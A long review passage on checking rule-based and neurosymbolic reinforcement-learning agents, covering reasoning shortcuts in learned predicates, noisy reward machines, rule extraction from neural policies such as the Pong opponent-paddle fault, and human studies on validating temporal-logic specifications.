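| Penalty for neglecting some digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Redrawing the input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels and penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Redrawing the input requires the network to reconstruct the picture from its own predicates. This catches a detector that merges two digits but not one that swaps them, so it predictably had no effect here on its own. No single remedy solved the problem for any method, and no combination of remedies solved it for Semantic Loss.

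Systems that learned only to add three pairs of digits scored about 0 on the digits, while systems that learned to add and multiply the same pairs scored above 98 with all three methods. The benefit of the second task depends on the choice of examples, however. The overview claims that sums and products for 4, 5 and for 3, 2 leave only the intended grounding, but a system that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets all four answers right. A third pair, such as 5 and 3, would rule out this swap.

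Marconato and colleagues also used real driving scenes, with 21 predicates and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the predicates. With labelled predicates, it scored 68.2 on the actions and 60.5 on the predicates. A team that chose between these two systems by action score would pick the one with the lower predicate score.

Later methods need fewer labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), Andolfi and Giunchiglia have the network compare each new image with a few labelled examples and choose the meaning whose examples are most similar. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's score on the concepts rose from 4 to 96 per cent in the task with even and odd digits, and from 25 to 94 per cent in a logic task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that so few are enough because a single labelled image per digit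 can decide between groundings that fit the answers equally well. In the airlock, one labelled photograph of an open door would rule out the double inversion, if the detector generalises from it. But the method needs concepts that look distinct to the network, and the overview lists it among the remedies that did not prevent all shortcuts in the driving task.

If the agent learns its rules as well as its predicates, the rules can compensate for bad detectors. The overview describes a system that has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, with no training example in which an even digit comes before an odd one. It can get every training example right but answer −1 for the missing case, as it would if it subtracted one inverted predicate from the other. Labelling the predicates improves them but doesn't guarantee that the system finds the right rule. Agents in the style of NUDGE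 could have the same problem if they also have to learn their own groundings.

### Swapped predicates in reinforcement learning

Most neurosymbolic agents work in environments like DoorKey, which supply the symbols directly, so researchers have had little reason to look for shortcuts. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) is an exception. One of its agents must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door, while avoiding lava. It sees only images and learns its detectors from the rewards. The pickaxe and the gem have the same role in the task, so the agent can swap their names.

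The paper also presents an algorithm that finds all such shortcuts in a task description. The overview reports that commonly used task descriptions had an extremely high number of them, but that they did not harm learning on a single task because the agent still told all the relevant objects apart. The shortcuts become harmful when somebody reuses the detectors. For example, an agent with the two names swapped would fetch the gem when given a new instruction to fetch the pickaxe.

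### How a detector error carries through a reward machine

Even a detector that tracks the right thing makes mistakes, and these can build up in tasks with several stages. In a reward machine, each transition between stages has a condition on the predicates and a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each stage as a record of the agent's progress toward its goal. The agent needs this record because the right action in the same place can differ between stages.

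*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mining robot. The robot starts in the stage "no gold", moves to "has gold" when it digs up gold, and receives a reward of 1 if it then reaches the depot. It cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite and has only an estimated probability of gold for each square. The paper compares three ways of working out the current stage.

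The simplest method is to round each estimate to true or false. One square with pyrite has an estimate of 0.6, so a robot that digs there concludes that it has gold. No arrow leads back to "no gold", so this mistake affects every later decision. The robot typically dug at that square and went straight to the depot with nothing of value.

Keeping the probabilities seems safer, but it can fail too. Suppose the robot digs at a square with an estimate of 0.3. If it treats every dig as a separate chance, its belief that it has gold after k digs is

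1 − 0.7ᵏ

The calculated belief that the square contains gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. It should stay at 0.3, because the square either contains gold or doesn't, however often the robot digs. Robots that used this method dug repeatedly in the same place to raise the belief.

The third method trains a network to estimate the stage directly from everything the agent has seen, so it can learn that repeated observations of one square are not independent. In all four test environments, it performed about as well as an agent that knew the true stage.

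The other two methods failed in different places. In a driving task, the agent has to collect a package and gets a penalty when it returns home if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light while reversing. The chance of red was usually below a half, so the rounding agent treated the light as "not red" and often reversed through red lights. The agents that kept probabilities waited for green.

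In a cleaning task, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can only find out by entering the kitchen. An agent that treats each step outside as a new chance assigns each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98 per cent, of being done after ten steps. The true chance that all three are done is about 4 per cent. This agent wandered outside and never cleaned, while the rounding agent treated every chore as undone and went in to clean.

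All these agents received correct rewards in training and had the same reward machine, so reading the driving task's machine would not have shown which agent would run the light. The successful method has a practical drawback, since it needs examples labelled with the true stage and a new network for each reward machine.

### GRAIL and the meaning of "left of"

Some predicates need a different grounding in each environment. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform as the ladder, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the right at any depth. BlendRL handled this with hand-written code. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) replaced that code with small networks that learn during play. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1.

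An agent trained on reward alone could swap the meanings of "left" and "right", so a language model (GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet) first writes a generic version of each predicate as a short program. During training, an extra term in the loss compares the learned predicate with this program at 49 × 49 possible offsets and penalises differences. The designers can fade this term out to let the agent adapt the predicate to the game. The list of predicates and the rules stay fixed, and the object positions come from the game's memory.

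In the first of two training phases, the agent plays without enemies, uses only its rules and gets rewards only for major goals. The second phase freezes the predicates, brings back the enemies and trains a neural policy alongside the rules. These are the average scores from the first phase.

| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
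| Claude, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL scores close to the experts' predicates in Kangaroo, where the unchanged programs do badly. In Seaquest, predicates learned from reward alone scored nearly as well as the experts', although nothing in their training tied them to their names. This makes the score a doubtful test of whether predicates mean what their names say.

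In the full games, GRAIL with Claude had the highest Kangaroo score, 8,155, but reached the joey 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert predicates. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so 1.05 times per game.

To test whether the predicates matched their names, Shindo and colleagues drew heatmaps. They fixed a ladder in place, moved the player across the screen and coloured each position by the truth value of a predicate such as left_of_ladder. They then compared the maps by eye with those of the experts' code and the language models' programs. Many looked sensible, but in some runs left_of_ladder was also true near a ladder on a different platform, and on_ladder had higher truth values on the top platform even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top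 caused the second error, and say that such errors typically arise when the extra loss term is too weak.

The heatmaps do test grounding, and they revealed faults that the scores had not. But the published maps of successful predicates in Kangaroo come from the best run, and nobody checked the predicates against labelled examples. The extra loss term can't be used to measure meaning either, because the Kangaroo agents got better as their predicates moved away from the language model's version. Even successful predicates can mislead a reader. In the skiing game, left_of_flag came to mean roughly "to the left of a flag that is still ahead", which suits a skier going downhill but is not what the name means. Heatmaps are also practical only because each predicate depends on two numbers, and a detector that works from camera images can't be plotted this way.

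### What to check besides the rules

A reviewer needs labelled examples for every predicate, including cases where it should be false. If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen examples, its error rate in similar situations is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Random examples may still miss important cases. A detector that confuses pedestrians with red lights will seem accurate if the two usually appear together, so the reviewer should deliberately include scenes with a pedestrian at a green light and scenes with a red light on an empty road. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since the 21 predicates in the driving task can combine in about two million ways.

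The rules can guide the choice of examples to label. The overview describes a program, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, and it can be run before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the rules as a set of constraints and checks whether the correct grounding is the only solution. For the airlock, such an analysis would find the double inversion and show the reviewer which labels to collect.

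If labels are scarce, developers can train several detectors from different starting points and compare them. When the detectors all give the right answers but disagree about a predicate, training has not fixed that predicate's meaning. The overview recommends this comparison but notes that agreement proves little, because the detectors may all have learned the same shortcut.

Tests outside the training conditions should change whatever made the shortcut possible. For the digits, that means using pairs with one even and one odd digit, and for the airlock, a task in which the robot must choose a door. The reviewer should repeat these tests whenever somebody adds a rule, even if the detectors have not changed, because the new rule may depend on a distinction that the old rules did not. For tasks with stages, the reviewer also has to compare the agent's estimate of its stage with the true stage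 over whole episodes. The cleaning agent's estimate of whether a given chore was done was correct on its first step and badly wrong ten steps later.

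## Rules extracted from trained neural policies

Most trained agents contain only a network, so reviewers have to extract rules from a record of the agent's behaviour. They must then check that the rules describe the agent correctly, as well as that each predicate means what its name suggests. Reading extracted rules has still exposed a fault in agents that play Pong, one of the simplest video games.

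### Fitting rules to a network

Researchers usually start by running the trained network and recording the action it takes in each situation. They then fit a decision tree or a list of rules that predicts the action from the situation. (A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through it amounts to an if-then rule.) Next they measure *fidelity*, the share of situations in which the rules choose the same action as the network. Finally, they use the rules to play the game and compare the return with the network's.

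*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) followed this procedure with 1,000 recorded episodes per game. For Atari games, a neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, so the trees test numbers that have no names, and a language model puts the result into words. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games. The rule "always take that action" would have perfect fidelity for this agent, so perfect fidelity here would not show that the extraction method is good.

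Recording only the network's own games causes trouble later. Once the rules make a small mistake, they can reach a situation that the network never got into and that the recordings don't cover. A method called DAgger therefore lets the rules play, looks up what the network would have done in each situation they reached, adds these cases to the data and fits the rules again. VIPER, a variant, also gives each state s a weight of

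V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

which is the value of the state minus the value of the worst action there. A mistake in front of lava then counts for much more than a wasted step. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks and found that DAgger gave better returns than plain recording in simple control tasks and simulated robots.

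*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extracted rules from networks that land a simulated spacecraft. With plain recording, more detailed rules agreed with the network more often, but they crashed the lander at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240. With DAgger, the return rose to 155, compared with 221 for the network.

### Twenty disagreements in a thousand

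Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recorded decisions, 20 of them with lava directly ahead, and the rules agree with the network 980 times.

| | No lava ahead | Lava ahead | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Rules agree with the network | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 0% | 98% |

The figure of 98 per cent is correct, but the rules are wrong about every decision that determines whether the agent survives. If the network turns away from the lava and the rules move the agent forward, an agent that runs the rules will die. For a reviewer, it is worse if the rules turn away and the network goes forward, because the reviewer will read a sensible rule and approve a network that walks into lava. This could realistically happen, since a program that looks for short rules loses little accuracy by ignoring a situation that makes up 2 per cent of its data.

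Reviewers can calculate fidelity separately for the dangerous situations, but they need many examples. Even if the rules had agreed with the network in all 20, the true disagreement rate in such situations could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

Garrido-Merchán uses an exact formula for what disagreements cost, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

return of network − return of rules = (1 ÷ (1 − γ)) × Σ d(s)A(s)

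The sum covers only the states in which the network and the rules disagree. d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and A(s) is what an agent following the rules would gain by taking the network's action once in that state. Fidelity depends on d(s) but not on A(s). A disagreement between two equally good moves does not affect performance, and where A(s) is negative, the rules choose the better move.

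Someone who knows only the fidelity has to assume the worst possible A(s) in every state. In a small key-and-door puzzle from the same paper, the rules disagreed with the network 5 per cent of the time. The worst-case formula limits the resulting loss to about 990, which is useless because the best possible return in that puzzle is 0.81. The rules actually scored 0.07 more than the network's top-rated actions.

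The fidelity of extracted rules to their network does not reliably predict their return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple formula that matched a Ms. Pac-Man network on 82.9 per cent of decisions but played badly, and a tree for the game RoadRunner that matched its network on only 54.7 per cent but scored slightly higher than the network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that matched its network well on recorded states but switched rapidly between pushing the cart in opposite directions when it was in control.

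Garrido-Merchán's example from CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, is the most problematic for someone checking an agent by reading its rules. Nine rules push the cart towards the side on which the pole is tipping, as a textbook would recommend. They agree with the network about 90 per cent of the time, but they score about 210 while the network scores 490. It took about 34 rules to reach 473.

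### An agent near lava

In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) extracted rules from a DQN agent that crosses a five-by-five grid. The agent earns up to 1.9 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for stepping into lava, which ends the episode. Its network receives an image of the whole grid, but the rules can refer only to a three-by-two patch in front of the agent. The team recorded 1,500 episodes from three training runs and fitted rules in two stages, first for whether to go forward or turn, then for which way to turn.

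| Extracted rule | How often the agent did this |
|---|---|
| Turn if there is lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn if there is a wall ahead | 58% |
| Turn right if there is a wall on the left | 88% |
| Turn right if the goal is on the right | 100% |
| Turn right if there is lava ahead and ahead to the right | 85% |
| Turn right if there is lava ahead, and the squares ahead to the right and on the left are empty | 69% |

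The agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes, with a mean reward of 1.83. The rules predicted the direction of turns with an accuracy of 84 per cent and an F1 score of 83. For the choice between forward and turn, the accuracy was 80 per cent but the F1 score was only 62. If that score refers to turning, the rules made about 12 mistakes for every 10 turns they predicted correctly. In that case, always predicting "forward" would have been right between 64 and 84 per cent of the time, so the extracted rules may have added very little.

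The rule about walls also describes the agent poorly, since the agent moved forward into the wall 42 per cent of the time. McCarthy and colleagues mention that the agent sometimes got stuck until time ran out, and a few such episodes could account for many of these moves.

The rule "turn if there is lava ahead" has the higher agreement, at 99 per cent, but its omission is more serious because the agent walked into the lava in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. McCarthy and colleagues report this, but someone who read only the rule would conclude that the agent always turns. They also suggest feeding such rules back to the agent as constraints. That could prevent the deaths, but the rule would then be an instruction rather than a summary of what the network had learned.

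### Extracting rules that are already known

Wumpus World is a puzzle set in a four-by-four cave that contains gold, several pits and a monster, the Wumpus. The agent feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the Wumpus, and it wins by carrying the gold back to the entrance. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) trained three DQN agents for this puzzle and wrote a fourth by hand in first-order logic, which has variables and predicates like those in the DoorKey rules. They then fitted a decision tree to the behaviour of each of the four agents. Each tree was correct about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers counted two rules as similar if they shared at least 60 per cent of their combined conditions.

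| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Extracted rules | Similar to the logic agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DQN | 31.5% | 71.7% | 12 | 4 |
| DQN with more reward for exploring | 38.0% | 79.0% | 12 | 5 |
| The same, with a memory | 45.2% | 85.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 100% | 9 | n/a |

Pawlicki and colleagues found this way that the basic DQN agent, after bumping into a wall, turned in only 83 of 2,030 cases and walked into the wall again in the rest. They suspect it had learned to take the small penalty for a bump rather than risk falling into a pit.

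The logic agent allows a check on the extraction itself, because people wrote its real rules. One of them is to shoot an arrow once the agent has worked out where the Wumpus is. The extracted set has no rule for shooting, because the agent did it too rarely. Another extracted rule, with its predicates slightly renamed, is:

`turn ← onEntrance, not hasGold, not breeze, not bump`

All four conditions hold when the game begins, and turning changes none of them, so an agent that ran the nine extracted rules would spin on the first square until time ran out. The original agent survives every game and wins half of them. It remembers which squares it has visited and which are safe, but the tree received only what the agent sensed at the moment. Pawlicki and colleagues do not report the extracted rules' returns, which would have revealed the problem. They do warn that the original agent may never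 follow some of the rules, and that the rules may leave out some of its common habits.

### DoorKey as a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán turned trained PPO networks into programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and ran the programs. The agent follows the first rule in the list that applies. Fifteen networks learned DoorKey on an eight-by-eight grid. The programs extracted from them had a median of nine rules and an average fidelity of 90.7 per cent, and they also worked on grids of other sizes.

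| Agent | 6×6 | 8×8 (training size) | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Decision tree using grid coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |

The coordinate trees had a median of 359 end points and failed completely on new grid sizes, because a question such as "is the agent in column 5 or beyond?" means something different on a grid of another size. Trees that used the same kind of predicates as the Prolog rules performed about as well as the rules. Much of the skill therefore comes from the predicates, one of which calculates the shortest path to an object and returns the next move.

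Leaving out two fallback rules and simplifying the names, one of the published programs is:

`goto(goal) ← pathTo(goal)`

`pickup ← facingKey`

`toggle ← facingDoor, carryingKey`

`toggle ← facingDoor`

`goto(key) ← pathTo(key)`

`goto(door) ← pathTo(door)`

Garrido-Merchán describes it as a strategy that a person could have written, and mentions toggling the door only when the agent has the key. But the fourth rule doesn't require the key. An agent that faces the locked door without it will keep toggling the door, to no effect, until the episode ends, and will never reach the rule for fetching the key. Judging by the scores, agents seldom get into this position, so the mistake would be easy to miss both in the returns and in a quick reading of the rules.

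A similar mistake was found, however, in the smaller key-and-door puzzle, which has 16,944 reachable states. A search program edits the rules and keeps an edit only if an exact calculation shows a higher return. Starting from rules extracted from poorly trained networks, with an average return of 0.60, the search reached the best possible return of 0.81 in 14 of 15 cases. Garrido-Merchán also asked Anthropic's language model Claude to diagnose three of the weak rule lists. Claude found that a condition in the rule for walking to the key left an agent without the key stranded beside the door, and it wrote new rules. After one or two edits to each list, all three returns rose to 0.81, from 0.50, 0.50 and 0.34.

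This is a complete repair, which the work on NUDGE lacked, but Claude knew in advance that the three programs were failing. The repaired programs also no longer describe the networks well. Across all 15 cases, the search for better rules raised the average disagreement with the network from 29 to 32 per cent. This is a problem if the rules are meant to show what the network does, though not if the program will replace the network.

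### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a small neural network. The VIPER algorithm then turns this network into a decision tree, which plays in its place.

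When they followed the tree through a moment of play, they saw that its choice depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. They then examined how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's (99.6 per cent). An agent that copies the opponent's height will therefore usually be in the right place to hit the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

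To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, all trained on the normal game, dropped to the level of random play. Reading the SCoBots' rules had thus led the team to a fault in the deep agents, from which nobody had extracted any rules. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the fault. They marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sound player.

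Removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent can use corrected the fault. The resulting SCoBots could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. They averaged 17.5 on the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBots that had the opponent in their list, so the normal game's score could not have revealed the fault.

The tree gave the team good reason to be suspicious, but it could not have shown on its own whether the agent was following the ball or the opponent's paddle. Because the two move together, rules about either one will fit recordings of normal games almost equally well. If somebody had extracted rules from an ordinary Pong network that followed the opponent, using predicates for only the ball and the agent's own paddle, they would probably have found a tidy, high-fidelity rule about following the ball. Only a game in which the ball and the opponent's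 paddle move separately can show which one the agent uses.

To notice a faulty rule, the reader also has to find it odd. Delfosse and colleagues knew that a Pong player should watch the ball, but someone less familiar with the game might think that relying on the opponent's position is good tactics. The faulty door rule in the Prolog program is harder to spot because toggling a door when facing it seems reasonable.

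### Simplified Atari games

A year later, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested how common such faults are. They changed values in the games' memory to make the games easier, or at least no harder for people, because an agent that does worse in a harder game may be failing only because of the extra difficulty. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts.

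Across 17 games and about 30 such variations, every type of agent scored lower on average than in the original games. SCoBots lost the least, about 20 per cent. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, also declined but stayed above human level on average. The 128 people tested adapted far better than the agents. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each.

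Shortcuts therefore seem to be a normal result of training an agent on one fixed game, not a peculiarity of Pong. However, a lower score doesn't identify the shortcut. A network that was never trained on stationary cars might fail because the scene is unfamiliar rather than because it watches the wrong object. To find out which, someone still has to form a specific hypothesis, perhaps by reading extracted rules, and design a test for it.

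### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with human readers are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues rely on measurements that a computer can make. They use the time a policy takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working through a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy by rewriting it in plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out in order. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same result regardless of size, which contradicts studies in which people found small trees easier to understand than large ones.

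Unfolded trees were easier to read than neural networks when readability was measured by time. When it was measured by size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because someone reading the whole policy has to go through every path in the tree, while an agent follows only one. No type of policy was best in every task. A small neural network gave the best compromise between return and readability in the spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did in Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state.

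Kohler and colleagues show that results from their measures agree with earlier studies of human readers, but they ran no new study with people. The measures also capture only how hard a policy is to read. A Pong tree that compares the agent's paddle with the opponent's paddle takes as long to run as one that compares the agent's paddle with the ball. The two programs would also be the same size in unfolded code, where both objects are numbered inputs.

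## Experiments on whether people can validate formal rules

Kohler and colleagues measured how much work it takes to read a policy, but a person can do that work and still reach the wrong conclusion. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people rules, ask a question with a known answer and count the mistakes. Few have done so, and most of those who have used formal specifications rather than learned policies. Their participants made many mistakes, even about small grid games. In one experiment, participants tended to approve specifications that allowed the agent to lose.

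### "Always" and "eventually"

Two of the experiments used signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how measured quantities, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, must behave within certain time limits. Both relied on the operators G and F. G[a,b], read as "always", means a condition holds at every step from a to b. F[a,b], read as "eventually", means it holds at one or more of those steps.

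Suppose an agent wins by reaching a goal square within 30 steps, and loses if it comes within one square of an opponent. The opponents stand still. If d is the distance to the nearest opponent and g is the distance to the goal, a designer might write:

`G[0,30](d > 1) and F[0,30](g < 1)`

The agent may follow any route that satisfies the formula. The specification is *valid* if every such route wins, and here every one does. Now suppose the designer had typed 20 in place of the first 30:

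`G[0,20](d > 1) and F[0,30](g < 1)`

Many routes satisfy this formula and win, such as a direct one that keeps its distance from opponents and reaches the goal in 12 steps. But the agent could also satisfy the formula and lose, by wandering for 24 steps, passing right next to an opponent at step 25 and reaching the goal at step 30. The specification is therefore invalid, but a reviewer who pictures only sensible routes will approve it.

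### Approving specifications that allow a loss

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave this kind of task to 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved and were missing from some maps. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, chosen at random, and had three possible answers:

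- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because it allows blue to lose.

Some cases showed the specification as a raw formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, which is higher than the participants' average.

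The participants did lean towards that answer. Siu and colleagues measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. For valid specifications, right answers outnumbered wrong ones (d = 0.82). For specifications that allowed blue to lose, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by a larger margin (d = −1.12). They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who did this would miss the mistyped 20 above.

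Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formula, the text and the tree, so the notation does not seem to explain participants' errors. Participants liked the text best, and several asked for symbols to be spelled out, but spelling them out did not detectably improve accuracy. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, although participants gave slightly more wrong answers on the longer ones.

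Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was weak (0.28). Only 13 of the 62 participants rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5. These 13 were very confident, and their confidence was not significantly higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right (d = 0.12), but the difference was too small to be useful. Asking people how sure they were would therefore not have identified the reliable answers in either group.

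Siu and colleagues also looked at how other researchers had supported their claims that formal specifications are interpretable. They searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three of the 25 cited research on how people understand explanations, but none used that research in its proposed method. No paper had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors. The search covered only temporal logic, so it doesn't directly cover agents like NUDGE, but the people who read NUDGE's rules had also built the agent.

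### Drawing routes before answering

A year later, Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples, a teaching method known as active learning. They used the simpler game from the opening example, where the task is to reach the goal within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from the red players. The specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. Each of the 55 participants judged ten of them and had only two possible answers, valid or invalid.

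One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Before answering "valid", the other two groups had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification. The other got no feedback.

| Group | Participants | Excluded | Accuracy | Average time |
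|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

(Four more participants thought aloud during the task, and the analysis left them out.)

All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent and produced no clear gain, though the groups were too small to rule one out. The figures in the table give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −6 to +16 points for the benefit of drawing with feedback. A gain of 16 points would matter a good deal to anyone relying on such reviews.

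Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who they judged had given up, using criteria set after the experiment. They excluded people who only answered questions for spending less than a minute per question, and people who had to draw for spending less than two minutes per question or for repeatedly giving nonsense routes or surrendering. The exclusions are reasonable for measuring what people can do when they try, but they probably make the accuracy figures too high as a guide to ordinary reviewing, in which some people also stop trying.

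The routes are more informative than the scores. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes did not satisfy the specification, although participants were told to draw only routes that did and could always have found one. Some routes missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. With feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 routes.

People who drew correct routes were more likely to answer correctly when the specification was valid, but more likely to answer incorrectly when it was invalid. These participants probably drew three winning routes that obeyed the invalid specification, which is easy even when a specification is faulty, and concluded that it was valid. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" had drawn a losing route that the specification did not actually allow. They were marked correct despite this mistake, so the scores somewhat overstate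 how well people understood the formulas.

One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If even such a robot could not get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. A reviewer using this method looks for the worst behaviour the specification allows instead of the behaviour its writer intended. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find such cases, or recruiting people who already do so for a living, such as lawyers and compliance officers, but they did not test either idea.

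### Comparing 45 per cent with 65 per cent

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent in the 2024 experiment and 45 per cent in the 2023 one, but this does not mean that people had got better at the task. Someone who guesses is right a third of the time with three answers and half of the time with two. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides by the most that anyone could gain over guessing:

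(0.45 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.18  (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.30

The correction shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12. The comparison is still rough, because the correction assumes that people who don't know the answer spread their guesses evenly, but the 2023 participants leaned towards "valid". The games and specifications also differed. Hurley and colleagues paid $2 for each correct answer instead of $0.67, and they removed people who had given up.

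It is also unclear whether the bias towards answering "valid" recurred. In the 2024 experiment, whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly, but with 43 people answering ten questions each, a moderate bias could have gone undetected. The participants who drew three winning routes that obeyed a faulty specification and then approved it made the mistake that Siu and colleagues had suspected.

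Suppose one specification in ten is faulty, and a reviewer judges both valid and faulty ones correctly 65 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 specifications, the reviewer approves 585 of the 900 valid ones and 35 of the 100 faulty ones. Faulty specifications therefore make up 5.6 per cent of those approved (35 ÷ 620), down from 10 per cent before the review. This reduces the risk, but not nearly enough to rely on the review, which also rejects 315 valid specifications. A reviewer strongly inclined to answer "valid" would reduce the risk less.

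### What trained readers get wrong

People trained in formal notation also make mistakes, and some older studies show which ones. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot ran four experiments with a total of 120 people who knew Z, a notation for specifying software. One experiment, with 40 participants, was about if-then statements. An example from the earlier grid games would be the rule "if there is lava ahead, the agent turns". A reader might face four kinds of question about this rule.

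| The reader learns that | Correct conclusion | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| there is lava ahead | the agent turns | 98% |
| the agent does not turn | there is no lava ahead | 83% |
| the agent turns | nothing follows | 85% |
| there is no lava ahead | nothing follows | 73% |

(The percentages come from Z statements of the same four forms, some about colours and shapes and some about things like reactors and libraries.)

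Almost all participants could reason from a rule's "if" part to its "then" part, but they had trouble recognising when a rule did not determine the answer. On the hardest tasks, up to 45 per cent reasoned backwards from the "then" part to the "if" part, as if lava were the only possible reason to turn.

Whether a reader can infer from an agent's turning that lava is ahead depends on how the agent uses its rules. The inference is valid if the agent acts only on its rules and the lava rule is the only one that recommends turning. If a second rule recommends turning at walls, the agent might be turning because of a wall instead. A reader therefore has to know all the rules and how the agent applies them, even to answer a question about one rule.

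In this experiment, participants got 90 per cent right with realistic material and 79 per cent with colours and shapes. In the other experiments, though, the group with abstract material did better on many tasks. Siu and colleagues, who summarise this work, explain that when specifications were about familiar things, people relied on what they already knew instead of on the logic. Predicate names carry the same risk. Someone who reads locked(door) already knows how doors behave and may not notice if the rules describe a door that behaves differently.

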